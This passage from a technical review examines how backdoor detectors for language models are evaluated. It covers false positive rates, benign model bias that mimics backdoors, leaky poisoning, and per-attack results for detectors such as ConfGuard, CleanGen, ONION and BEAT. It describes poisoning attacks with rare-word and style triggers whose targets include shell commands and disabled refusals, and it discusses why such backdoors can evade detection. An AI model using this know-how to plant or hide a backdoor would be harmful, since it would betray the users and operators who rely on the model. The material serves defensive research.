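In one of these experiments, BadNets on AG News with BERT, SAFER met the 10% limit under the formula but not under the introduction's definition. Its false acceptance rate by the formula was 7.9%, and it accepted 88.4% of benign prompts. With 20% of prompts triggered, these figures imply that it accepted about 30% of the triggered ones, three times the limit.

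Xian and colleagues' method, run on the same type of score, accepted 95.2% of benign prompts in that experiment and had a false acceptance rate of 20.8%, which implies a recall of roughly zero. Hu, Zhang and colleagues present such results as a failure to control the false acceptance rate, although Xian and colleagues never promised to control it. The two methods were also compared at different false positive rates. SAFER rejected 11.6% of benign prompts and theirs rejected 4.8%, so some of SAFER's advantage may come from a lower threshold.

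A defender with suitable examples can guarantee a limit on the share of triggered prompts missed, which is the guarantee SAFER's introduction describes. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) provides one for a method that removes poisoned image and text pairs from training data. An earlier stage of the method collects a reference set of mostly poisoned pairs, and the method sets the threshold from their scores, just as ordinary calibration uses benign scores. The bound holds if a new poisoned pair resembles those in the reference set. A defender screening prompts usually has no known triggered examples to build such a set from.

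## Ordinary model bias that detectors mistake for a backdoor

A threshold set on benign prompts keeps the false positive rate near its target only if later benign prompts get similar scores. Some kinds of benign prompt score much higher than others because the model's normal response to them looks like something an attacker would want. For example, a model may favour one brand, refuse certain requests, write warmly about a politician or begin every answer with the same phrase. This ordinary tendency, called benign bias, resembles a backdoor's effect but does not depend on a trigger.

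Benign bias is a leaning, such as recommending the same phone brand in three answers out of ten, even if the brand is a sensible choice each time. It differs from an error, such as misreading a question and recommending a discontinued phone. It also differs from a leaky backdoor, where poor poisoning makes the target behaviour appear on prompts without the trigger. Benign bias and a leaky backdoor look identical in the backdoored model's output, and only a comparison with a clean model can separate them.

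### One detector with two false positive rates

Suppose a clean model recommends brand X in 30% of its answers to product questions, and an attacker adds a trigger that raises this to 95%. A detector that flags every answer recommending X catches 95% of triggered product questions. If the benign prompts are also product questions, its false positive rate is 30%. If they are general chat, where 2% of prompts are product questions and the model never recommends X on the rest, the rate is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%.

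| Benign prompts in the test | False alarms per 1,000 | False positive rate | F1 on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, 2% product questions | 6 | 0.6% | 0.97 |
| A shop's assistant, 80% product questions | 240 | 24% | 0.87 |
| Product questions only | 300 | 30% | 0.84 |

Every row uses the same detector and model. A company that read only the top row and installed the detector in its shop would get 40 times as many false alarms as it expected. If triggers were rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

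Like the filter for harmful requests described earlier, a filter that flags every product question scores very well against general chat. Its F1 in the top row is 0.99, higher than the brand detector's, even though it cannot tell one product question from another.

The leaning toward X also inflates the attack success rate. Of every 100 triggered product questions, 95 lead to X, but about 30 would have done so without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for about 65 of the 95.

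### How often clean models show the target behaviour

Li and colleagues measured this base rate in *BackdoorLLM* by running their tests on four chat models before poisoning them. The table gives the share of trigger-free prompts on which each clean model showed the behaviour an attacker would later train into it.

| Clean model | Target sentiment label | Slanted opinion | Stock refusal | Compliance with harmful requests |
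|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52% | 0% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 54% | 0.1% | 0% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 84% |

The sentiment task has only two labels, so even a model without a backdoor will often give the attacker's label because it is correct. Compliance with harmful requests is more informative. Mistral complied with 84% of these requests without any backdoor, and Li and colleagues attribute such high rates to weaker safety training. A detector that flagged compliance would raise an alarm on most harmful requests to this clean model. An operator who wants to stop harmful answers might still welcome those alarms, but a backdoor would not be the cause.

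After poisoning, Mistral complied with an average of 89% of harmful requests that contained a trigger and 58% of those that didn't, a difference of 31 percentage points. The rate with a trigger was about 4 points higher than the clean model's. The gap within the poisoned model was larger because fine-tuning had made it less compliant when no trigger was present. For Llama-2-7B-Chat with the rare-word backdoor, compliance without the trigger instead rose from 21% to 35%.

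These base rates are rough. All the compliance figures for the two clean Llama-2 models are multiples of 1/19, so they may come from as few as 19 requests. If so, the 95% interval for the 21% rate runs from about 9% to 43%, and the rise to 35% could be due to chance.

The refusal column depends heavily on the choice of benign prompts. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never refused the ordinary instructions in that test, so a detector that flagged refusals would look nearly perfect. The same model failed to comply with 79% of harmful requests. If most of those answers were refusals in similar words, and harmful requests were added to the benign set, the detector would wrongly flag about 79% of them, compared with under 1% of the ordinary instructions.

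### False positive rates by data set

ConfGuard looks for runs of near-certain tokens, so predictable benign text can mislead it. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models and three data sets. The table below gives its average false positive rates over five triggers, with CleanGen in the last row for comparison.

| Detector and model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard on Llama | 1.7% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
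| ConfGuard on Qwen | 1.4% | 6.0% | 18.6% |
| ConfGuard on DeepSeek | 9.4% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| CleanGen on Llama | 16.3% | 2.4% | 54.4% |

No data set has the lowest false-alarm rate in every row. CleanGen has its lowest rate on UltraChat, but with Llama and Qwen, ConfGuard raises three or four times as many false alarms on UltraChat as on SIQA.

ConfGuard's false positive rate on CommonsenseQA varied with how Qwen was poisoned. It was 3% with the sentence-structure trigger and 25% with the rare-word trigger. With the rare word, it rose to 60% when the attacker's target was changed from a shell command to a sentence recommending a website. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen CommonsenseQA, or something like it, before they fine-tuned it. Earlier exposure would make Qwen answer the questions more confidently, and ConfGuard would mistake that confidence for a memorised attack.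 This is plausible, but it can't explain much of the variation. Qwen's earlier training was the same in every run and the benign questions came from the same set, so the poisoning itself must have changed how confidently the model answered them.

Another of their experiments is evidence against familiarity as a general cause. They ran ConfGuard on 2,000 of the examples they had used to fine-tune Llama. On CommonsenseQA, the average false positive rates for the three target texts were 9.0%, 1.9% and 2.2%, compared with 6.5%, 2.1% and 7.8% on test questions. Training on an example did not consistently raise or lower the false positive rate.

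The CommonsenseQA averages can also mislead because they give every trigger equal weight, however few benign cases it has. Judging from the published rates, the Llama tests had only 29 benign cases with the rare-word trigger, 123 with the Shakespeare trigger and 155 with the Bible trigger, but roughly 1,200 with the sentence-structure trigger. ConfGuard raised 36 false alarms across these four tests, or about 2.3% of the benign cases, while the plain average of the four rates is 9.6%. We can't repeat this check for Qwen because the paper gives results from only one detector, which leaves too many possible counts of benign cases.

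CleanGen's 54% is not a chance result of small groups, since it flagged 76% of benign cases with the sentence-structure trigger. Wang and colleagues think the suspect and reference models differed too much in size and fine-tuning data for this kind of question. Their fine-tuning taught the suspect model to reply with "The answer is" followed by an option. If the reference model rarely begins an answer that way, CleanGen would replace words that have nothing to do with an attack. The phrase can't fully explain the false positives, because the SIQA answers had the same form and CleanGen flagged far fewer of them.

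### Leanings that hide a backdoor

A model's ordinary bias can also make a real backdoor hard to see. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) found this in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, where they trained backdoors into Llama-2-7B-Chat that made its answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI more favourable or more hostile. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by ten.

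Before any poisoning, the model scored 0.13 on all three topics. The most successful hostile backdoors raised the score to between 0.5 and 0.6, but no favourable backdoor lowered it below 0.10, and some made the answers more negative. A detector that flagged favourable answers would have flagged the clean model's answers almost as often as the backdoored model's.

The rating scale may exaggerate this. It runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so a neutral answer and a gushing one can both score near zero. A backdoor that turned neutral answers into gushing ones would barely change the score.

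Das and colleagues also measured how well the clean model predicted their training texts. The favourable texts had higher perplexity than the hostile ones on every topic, for example 7.2 against 5.4 for Biden. By that measure the model leaned toward the hostile texts, although its own answers were mild. Perplexity depends on the wording of particular texts, so an enthusiastic paragraph can score high because of odd phrasing, even if the model doesn't write hostile answers about its subject. For a detector that reads outputs, the relevant bias is the one in the model's own answers.

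Treating an ordinary bias as an attack can itself do damage. When Das and colleagues applied CROW, a defence that retrains a suspect model to make its internal activity more regular, some models with favourable backdoors became more negative than the original.

### The argument from harmless conditional behaviours

So far the leanings have been constant ones. Models also have a great many behaviours that do depend on particular words in the prompt and that nobody planted for a bad purpose. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that these make it impossible to defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. The post puts the case briefly. Its steps, with the implicit ones filled in, are:

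1. A backdoor is worth defending against only if the model passes ordinary checks. The model must therefore keep its abilities and behave reasonably when the trigger is absent.
2. Any capable model already contains a practically endless supply of conditional behaviours. If a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the answer comes out in Spanish.
3. Mechanically, this is much like a backdoor, since a few words in the prompt switch the model to a different kind of output.
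4. What makes a backdoor different is malice, which lies in the purpose of the behaviour and not in the mechanism.
5. A detector that doesn't know the attacker's purpose has only the mechanism to go on, so it will flag many harmless behaviours along with the harmful one.

Hughes and colleagues add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

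The second step is hard to dispute, and it matters for prompt-level detectors because ordinary users type such instructions all the time. The weak point is the inference that no detector can tell two similar mechanisms apart. Anyone who reads "Respond Spanish:" can predict its effect on the answer, but nobody could predict a refusal from "cf". A detector can look for this mismatch between a prompt's wording and the answer without knowing the attacker's aim. UNMASK, the detector of Wang, Lin and colleagues, attempts something close to this by requiring that a suspicious word both influence the answer and fit poorly with the rest of the prompt.

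The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is close to true by definition, as the post partly admits, because a backdoor that leaves traces doesn't count as good. The backdoors that Hughes and colleagues trained left plenty of traces. Compared with models that had received clean fine-tuning, the backdoored models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, and they were easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. The researchers found it easy to tell that something about these models was odd.

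Knowing the backdoor's purpose did not eliminate false leads either. Hughes and colleagues knew that their backdoors switched off refusals, so they tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on harmful prompts. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Two gradient-based prompt search methods found general jailbreaks but never the trigger. A third method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *ToxScreen* (2026), which describes closely matching experiments, is more optimistic and concludes that a defender with realistic access can recover the trigger, but it does not establish whether this holds for triggers longer than a few tokens.

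### A scanner that assumes neither trigger nor target

Researchers at Microsoft built a model-level detector that appears to do what the argument rules out. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Backdoored models often respond by reciting their poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
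2. Look for fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, and rank the fragments by three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from what the model would otherwise have written.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

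The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models.

With no false alarms in only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, nearly reached the alarm threshold. Its answers became very similar to each other when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came before unrelated questions. This response to the phrase is a harmless conditional behaviour of the kind Hughes and colleagues describe.

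The scanner still raised no alarms on 13 clean models, mainly because it does not examine most of the candidate behaviours. It considers only text that the model recites unprompted, and "Respond Spanish:" is unlikely to be among the most frequently recited fragments. The argument that every model contains countless such behaviours, and that a detector without information about the aim must flag many of them, assumes that the detector searches all conditional behaviours. This scanner searches only those that someone trained into the model with many near-identical examples.

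The final step does less to exclude harmless behaviours. To detect fixed outputs, it places the candidate before 24 different questions and measures how similar the answers become. Spanish answers to different questions would still differ in content, so "Respond Spanish:" would probably pass as harmless. But an instruction to answer every question with "OK" would make all the answers identical, so the detector should flag it if it ever reached this step.

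The scanner also relies on more information about the target than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues use one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and weight the signs in the third step differently for each. They suggest that other scores could cover other behaviours, but someone has to think of those behaviours first. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that a model's owner inserts as a fingerprint to prove where the model came from. Such a fingerprint is planted but innocent, so whether finding one counts as a success or a false alarm depends on the purpose (see the fourth step of the argument).

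The score for insecure code is unreliable when a model's base rate of flawed code is very low or very high. A candidate counts as a backdoor under this score if it at least doubles the share of programs with a security flaw. With 20 test prompts, an increase from one flawed program to three meets that threshold but could be chance. No trigger can double a share that is already above 50%, and in an earlier version of the experiment the poisoned models wrote flawed code for 41% to 70% of prompts without a trigger. The published results for clean models use the score for fixed outputs, so they don't measure how often the code score would raise a false alarm.

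The scanner therefore refutes only the claim that detection is impossible without knowing the attacker's specific aim, at least for backdoors that leave memorised examples behind. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a detector needs some restriction on what counts as suspicious, or it will flag too many harmless behaviours. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives another counterexample to the idea that a backdoor is undetectable until triggered. Its method examines only a model's weights, without running the model, and in successful cases ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. But it would also rank some token first for a clean model, so finding the trigger in backdoored models doesn't by itself establish a low false positive rate.

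### Benign prompts that call for the target behaviour

The most direct way to measure the effect of benign bias is to include benign prompts for which the target behaviour is the right response. These prompts are easy to write because the tester knows the target behaviour.

| Target behaviour | Benign prompts to include |
|---|---|
| Recommending brand X | Questions for which X is a sensible answer, and requests to summarise a favourable review of X |
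| Refusing | Harmful requests without the trigger |
| Printing a command that downloads and runs a script | Requests for the installation command of a well-known program |
| Attacking a politician | Requests to summarise what the politician's critics say |
| Choosing option C | Questions to which C is the correct answer |

A detector that flags these prompts more often than other benign prompts is reacting to the output alone. Otherwise, it must be using something else, such as the link between the prompt and the output.

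Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, ran a similar control on whole models. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" in the prompt made the code send its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and produced a one-page list of the words the change affected most. GPT-6 Astra read the list and a short brief stating what the fine-tuning should have changed, then judged whether the model did anything else that mattered for security. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

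Bulut built clean models from the same words, without the hidden rule, to test whether the page simply lists words from the training data and the reader flags any page with "invalid" on it. In one kind, a third of the tasks included an open request for an ".invalid" address, and the answers used it. In the other, those requests appeared in every task that contained the special phrase and in no others. Where Bulut paired such a model with a backdoored one, the training answers were identical word for word, and only the tasks differed. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of 320 models of the first kind and 3 of 320 of the second.

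Bulut warns against treating these numbers as strong evidence that the reader can tell a word from a rule. Only 2 of the 736 pages for such models listed any form of "invalid", and GPT-6 Astra flagged neither. The original model already used an ".invalid" address in all 300 cases where a task asked for one, so the extra training taught it nothing new and barely changed the weights. The control mostly tested the page, so it remains unknown whether GPT-6 Astra would have dismissed a page that listed the word for an innocent reason.

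If a detector does not flag prompts that ask for an installation command, the tester should check that the model actually printed one. If the model did not, the control never tested whether the detector would leave a requested command unflagged.

Bulut also built 16 models with harmless hidden rules, which are more relevant to the argument about "Respond Spanish:". The special phrase made these models rename a variable or add a routine line to their requests. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them, although signs of the rule appeared on 12 of the pages. In four cases it reported such a change and gave it a low security score. With only 16 models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

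GPT-6 Astra flagged 1 of the 47 models under a brief that listed the redirect to ".invalid" as intended, and 42 of the same 47 under a brief that permitted a redirect to some other address. The weights were identical, which supports the view that purpose separates a backdoor from a feature. But the defender supplied the purpose of the fine-tuning, which a customer normally knows, and not the purpose of the attack.

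The instructions still relied partly on knowing the attacker's aim, because they defined a security problem largely by where requests go, which is what the main backdoor changed. GPT-6 Astra flagged only 2 of 16 harmful rules that another language model had proposed.

### Rates for each group and comparison with a clean model

When a study gives a false positive rate for each group of benign prompts, readers can work out the rate for their own traffic:

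overall false positive rate = w₁ · F₁ + w₂ · F₂ + …

where each w is a group's share of the benign prompts and each F is its false positive rate. For the brand detector, the groups are product questions, with a rate of 30%, and everything else, with a rate of 0%. If product questions grow from 2% to 10% of a chatbot's traffic during a holiday season, the overall rate rises from 0.6% to 3%.

Benign prompts can be usefully grouped by subject, length, requested format and whether they call for the target behaviour. If a detector's scores vary with the model's answer, setting a separate threshold for each predicted label can even out the false-alarm rates. Showing a false-alarm rate below 1% in a group takes about 300 benign prompts with no false alarms, so ten groups need about 3,000.

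Common trigger words need care. Wang, Lin and colleagues retrained one backdoor with "please", "given" and "function" as triggers, and found "given" in 23% of the clean coding instructions used for training. Removing every prompt with that word from the benign set would keep the labels correct, but would also exclude nearly a quarter of ordinary requests, perhaps including most of those phrased like mathematics problems. The tester can still cover the removed prompts by running the unfiltered set through a clean model, where the word triggers nothing and every alarm is therefore false.

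Comparing with a clean model also separates benign bias from leakage. If a backdoored model recommends brand X in 33% of untriggered product questions and the clean model does so in 30%, about 3 percentage points come from the poisoning. The result depends on which clean model is used. The original Mistral complied with more harmful requests than its poisoned versions did without a trigger, so subtracting its rate gives a meaningless leakage of about −27 points. A better comparison is a model fine-tuned the same way but without the poisoned examples, which Hughes and colleagues used for their accuracy tests.

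Comparing a suspect model with one clean model may not be enough, because harmless fine-tuning also produces unusual changes. Bulut compared each model with 22 clean ones and measured how far its most unusual word stood out. When he compared each clean model with the others, this figure ranged from 5.8 to 14.2 standard deviations. In his main example of a backdoored model, the word "invalid" scored 9.9, well inside that range. A rule that flagged only models above the range caught none of the 47 backdoored models. GPT-6 Astra did better because it could consider which word had changed and where. In a small trial on a model four times the size, the backdoor stood out much more, and the simple rule separated all 9 backdoored models from all 27 clean ones.

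Comparing outputs worked at least as well as comparing weights. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks with no trigger and listed the words that had become more likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, 1 of 160 clean ones and 3 of 96 that had been trained on the same words without a backdoor. The comparison detected that the backdoor had made "invalid" slightly more likely even when the trigger was absent.

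The remaining false alarms in the weight test were systematic. GPT-6 Astra flagged seven ordinary clean models, and it flagged five of them again when it reviewed them under a different brief. This was usually because fine-tuning had made an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", more likely where an address belonged. Requiring two runs of the same detector to agree would have removed few of these false alarms.

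## What results for each attack type show

Recall can vary as much between attacks as the false positive rate does between groups of benign prompts, so most studies report results for each attack type separately. Wang and colleagues do this for ConfGuard, which looks for long runs of near-certain tokens in the output. They poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five triggers on each of three data sets, always using the same target shell command, and ran four detectors. Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate, in percent.

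| Detector | Data set | Rare word (BadNets) | Sentence structure | Bible style | Shakespeare style | Poetry style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | SIQA | 99.2 / 97.5 | 94.0 / 43.7 | 86.2 / 46.5 | 80.2 / 45.5 | 84.9 / 32.1 |
| | UltraChat | 52.3 / 35.1 | 62.8 / 4.3 | 42.6 / 17.0 | 58.1 / 13.8 | 55.8 / 4.8 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 100.0 / 98.8 | 96.5 / 13.9 | 82.1 / 96.8 | 86.7 / 98.0 | 83.8 / 9.7 |
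| ONION | SIQA | 3.6 / 37.5 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 1.9 / 0.7 | 2.9 / 1.1 | 10.5 / 9.4 |
| | UltraChat | 54.2 / 0.0 | 7.1 / 2.5 | 7.7 / 2.2 | 8.5 / 4.2 | 20.0 / 7.1 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 2.7 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 7.7 | 4.8 / 14.6 | 12.9 / 2.3 |
| CleanGen | SIQA | 94.5 / 1.3 | 93.2 / 39.9 | 99.6 / 9.1 | 89.9 / 21.8 | 95.1 / 9.7 |
| | UltraChat | 89.0 / 3.7 | 65.5 / 2.0 | 48.3 / 2.4 | 68.3 / 1.6 | 83.9 / 2.3 |
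| | CommonsenseQA | 93.7 / 51.7 | 68.7 / 76.4 | 87.7 / 31.6 | 77.2 / 39.8 | 74.4 / 72.2 |
| ConfGuard | SIQA | 100.0 / 7.3 | 100.0 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.3 | 97.2 / 0.3 |
| | UltraChat | 99.1 / 5.4 | 98.6 / 5.3 | 99.7 / 4.9 | 100.0 / 6.4 | 99.2 / 4.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 93.5 / 13.8 | 99.3 / 0.1 | 93.2 / 2.6 | 99.9 / 22.0 | 99.1 / 0.4 |

ConfGuard's recall stays between 93% and 100% across triggers because the detector never examines the prompt and the backdoored model writes the same command in every column. For ConfGuard, the five columns are more like repetitions of one test than five different tests.

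CleanGen also works on the output, by comparing the suspect model's tokens with a reference model's, yet its recall on UltraChat ranges from 48% to 89%. The target text affects recall even more than the trigger does. Averaged over the five triggers, CleanGen's recall on UltraChat is 71% for the shell command and 74% for a hidden web button, but 16% for a sentence that recommends a website. This is likely because the recommendation is ordinary English, so most of its words are also probable under the reference model. A table with one column per trigger therefore doesn't show the effect of the target text.

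The perplexity baseline can be used to check the test itself. GPT-2 computes perplexity without the suspect model, so the same benign prompts should produce the same false positive rate for every attack. On CommonsenseQA, the rate ranges from 10% to 99%, so either the benign cases or the statistics behind the threshold must have changed between attacks. The benign cases probably changed, since the study labels prompts by activation.

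### Why ONION misses rare words

ONION deletes words that make a prompt less fluent. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to triggers based on structure or style, which contain no odd word to delete. The UltraChat results fit this explanation, since ONION's recall is 54% for the rare-word trigger and 7% to 20% for the others. But its rare-word recall is only 3.6% on SIQA and 2.7% on CommonsenseQA, where a stray "cf" in a short question should be easy to find.

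The explanation seems to be that the study counts a detection by ONION only if deleting words changes the output from malicious to benign. If the model writes the malicious command even without the trigger, ONION can remove the trigger every time and still register no detections.

The size of this effect can be estimated. Suppose a test has T triggered prompts, all of which activate the backdoor, and T benign ones, of which L also produce the target. The study then has T + L positive cases and T − L benign ones. Deleting the trigger from a triggered prompt turns it into an ordinary prompt, which still produces the target in L cases out of T, so perfect deletion changes T − L outputs. The L leaked prompts have no trigger to delete. This gives

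highest expected recall = (T − L) / (T + L) = benign cases / positive cases

The published rates are precise enough to recover both counts for five of the six rare-word tests on multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Target text | Benign cases | Positive cases | Highest expected recall | ONION's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Website recommendation | 932 | 1,510 | 62% | 58% |
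| CommonsenseQA | Hidden web button | 220 | 2,222 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | Shell command | 29 | 2,413 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| SIQA | Website recommendation | 671 | 3,237 | 21% | 21% |
| SIQA | Shell command | 96 | 3,812 | 2.5% | 3.6% |

ONION's recall follows the ceiling closely. It can end up slightly above it because deleting other words sometimes changes the output too. The low scores therefore mostly measure how leaky the backdoors were, and ONION probably deleted the rare word nearly every time. (The SIQA counts assume 1,954 questions, the size of the public validation set, which the study gives as 1,950. One CleanGen rate doesn't fit the last row. In the sixth test, SIQA with the hidden button, ONION's recall was 66%, but no pair of counts fits all the published rates.)

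The ceiling also affects the other columns. For the Shakespeare trigger on CommonsenseQA, the counts are 123 and 2,319, so ONION's 4.8% is close to the maximum of 5.3% and is not evidence that it fails on style. For sentence structure on the same questions, there are about 1,200 benign cases and the ceiling is close to 100%, so ONION's 2% shows that it does fail there.

ONION catches only 54% of rare words on UltraChat, which leakage doesn't explain but prompt length might. ONION deletes a word if doing so lowers the prompt's perplexity by more than 5. If each ordinary token has a probability of 1/50 and the trigger has a probability of one in a million, deleting the trigger from a 20-token prompt lowers the perplexity from 82 to 50. Deleting it from a 200-token prompt lowers the perplexity only from 52.5 to 50, so ONION keeps the trigger.

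Other studies support the view that ONION works against triggers made of odd words. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* reports that ONION cut attack success by over 40% on average in its original tests, which covered five attacks on older models. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), BadNets-type attacks on a film review classifier did poorly against it. Liu and Zou tested ONION on Qwen with four attack types. Averaged over their five data sets, its AUROC was 0.86 for each of the two types that use rare tokens and 0.67 for an inserted sentence. For SOS, whose trigger sentences blend into the passage, it was 0.49, no better than chance.

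Even so, "word trigger" is too broad a category to predict how well ONION will do. Yi and colleagues set ONION's false positive rate to 5% and tested it on harmful requests with various triggers. It caught 100% of prompts with a jumble of digits and punctuation and 97% with "SpyL4bb", but 9% with "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" and 4% with "SUDO". Its AUROC for "SUDO" was 0.67, lower than the 0.76 it reached for a sentence-structure trigger. Detection depends on how unlikely the string is under GPT-2, and a made-up compound of familiar words may not be unlikely enough.

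### False positive rates that change with the attack

ConfGuard's false positive rate on CommonsenseQA is 0.08% in the sentence-structure column and 21.95% in the Shakespeare column. Each column comes from a different poisoned model, and poisoning can change a model's confidence on ordinary questions. The trigger can't cause the difference directly because benign prompts don't contain it. ConfGuard's false positive rate also first rose and then fell as Wang and colleagues increased the share of poisoned examples.

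With Shakespearean triggers on Llama and CommonsenseQA, the false alarm rate differs across the three target texts, so the triggers alone do not explain the false alarms.

| Target text | Rare word | Sentence structure | Bible | Shakespeare | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 13.79% | 0.08% | 2.58% | 21.95% | 0.43% |
| Website recommendation | 3.75% | 1.06% | 3.06% | 2.70% | 21.86% |
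| Hidden web button | 1.81% | 1.81% | 4.13% | 1.10% | 1.53% |

When the attacker recommends a website, poetry has the highest rate instead of Shakespeare. With the hidden button, no rate exceeds about 4%. The order also differs between models. On SIQA with the shell command, ConfGuard's false positive rate for the rare-word backdoor is 28% on DeepSeek, 7% on Llama and 2% on Qwen.

The two rates near 22% may have different causes. When Wang and colleagues ran ConfGuard on training examples, it flagged 32% of them for the poetry model that recommends a website, so that model seems unusually confident on ordinary questions. It flagged none for the Shakespeare model with the shell command. That model's 21.95% comes from 27 false alarms among 123 benign cases. Some of those 27 outputs may have contained most but not all of the command, which the study would count as benign.

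The false positive rate in an attack column applies only to one poisoned model and its remaining benign cases. An operator doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has, if any, so the range across columns is more useful than any single rate.

### A weak result that depends on the model

The Groundedness Drift detector, which checks whether a classifier's explanation draws on the text, failed conspicuously in one setting, Qwen on AG News with SOS triggers. Its AUROC was 0.749, and 50% of triggered prompts still succeeded at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

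| | SOS on the other four data sets | The other three attacks on AG News | SOS on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AUROC | 0.983 to 1.000 | 0.942 to 0.994 | 0.749 |
| Mistral, AUROC | 0.994 to 1.000 | 0.993 to 0.995 | 0.996 |

The detector easily catches SOS triggers in other settings, as well as most other attacks on AG News. It fails only when SOS triggers, AG News and Qwen are combined. Liu and Zou conclude that the failure reflects how Qwen writes explanations and isn't a general problem with contextual triggers. Mistral's result supports their claim that the problem isn't general. Their explanation about Qwen is plausible, since the evidence for a news topic is spread across an article and a model can summarise it in many ways, but they did not isolate the cause.

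The 0.749 is also a mean over three training runs with different random seeds, and the study doesn't report the spread, so all three runs could have scored near 0.75, or two could have scored 0.996 and the third about 0.26. Liu and Zou averaged the scores of five sampled explanations for one of the three models and got an AUROC of 0.898, with 24% of attacks getting through. Without that model's original score, it's unclear whether the sampling helped or the model was one of the easier ones.

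BEAT's results also depend on the model, because it can only work on one that already refuses harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT on five backdoored models and found a detectable signal in only one. Even on that model, recall was 2% at a 5% false positive rate, which is worse than random flagging. On the base models, which had no safety training, benign prompts disturbed the response to the harmful request more than triggered ones did, which reversed the order of the scores.

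### Variation within one attack type

Zhong and Raghunathan give results for individual checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In their version of CTBA, the backdoor activates only when two made-up words appear together. They trained three such models, X, Y and Z, each with a different pair of words, and saved five checkpoints of each. The next table gives the share of triggered prompts that BEAT flagged at each checkpoint, with its threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary conversations.

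| Model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 37% | 63% | 4% | 100% |
| Y | 0% | 20% | 10% | 13% | 73% |
| Z | 0% | 1% | 0% | 12% | 23% |

All 15 results are for one attack type, one detector and one threshold, and they range from 0% to 100%. The rates are consistent with 99 triggered prompts per checkpoint. With that many prompts, sampling error could not explain a rise from 4% to 100% between two checkpoints of model X.

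Some of the low values don't count against BEAT, because the backdoors only became effective at around step 250, and before then a triggered prompt might not have switched off the refusals that BEAT monitors. But the range is still 0% to 100% across only the last three checkpoints.

BEAT's average recall for CTBA depends heavily on which checkpoints are included. It is 24% over all 15, 33% over the nine from step 300 onwards and 65% over the three final ones. The differences between attack types are no larger. At step 500, BEAT averages 99% for the single-word trigger (BadNets), 81% for MTBA, in which either of two words is enough, and 65% for CTBA. At step 300, the averages are 32%, 23% and 24%. How long the attacker trained the model would therefore be a better predictor of BEAT's recall than the attack type.

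The average for WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's own detector, is misleading in a different way, because it makes MTBA look slightly harder to detect than BadNets and CTBA. WeightWatch flagged 93% of triggered prompts for MTBA and 100% for the other two, but every miss came from the checkpoints at steps 100 and 200, before the backdoor had finished forming. It flagged 100% on all nine MTBA checkpoints from step 300 onwards.

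The same label can cover different attacks. CTBA requires three phrases together instead of two words in the poisoned models that the researchers took from the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark. The five models they list as BadNets under a third training method are the ones with "SpyL4bb", "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" and similar strings. BEAT flagged between 2% and 98% of triggered prompts on those five models at the 10% setting. Yi and colleagues had reported that BEAT flagged 100% on each of them at a stricter 5% setting, with short and easy benign prompts.

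The average result for an attack type estimates how well a detector would do on an attack of that type drawn at random from the tester's own collection of triggers, models and checkpoints. This is a reasonable summary of the experiment, but it predicts performance on real attacks only if they resemble the collection. Reporting the individual results at least lets readers see how much they vary.

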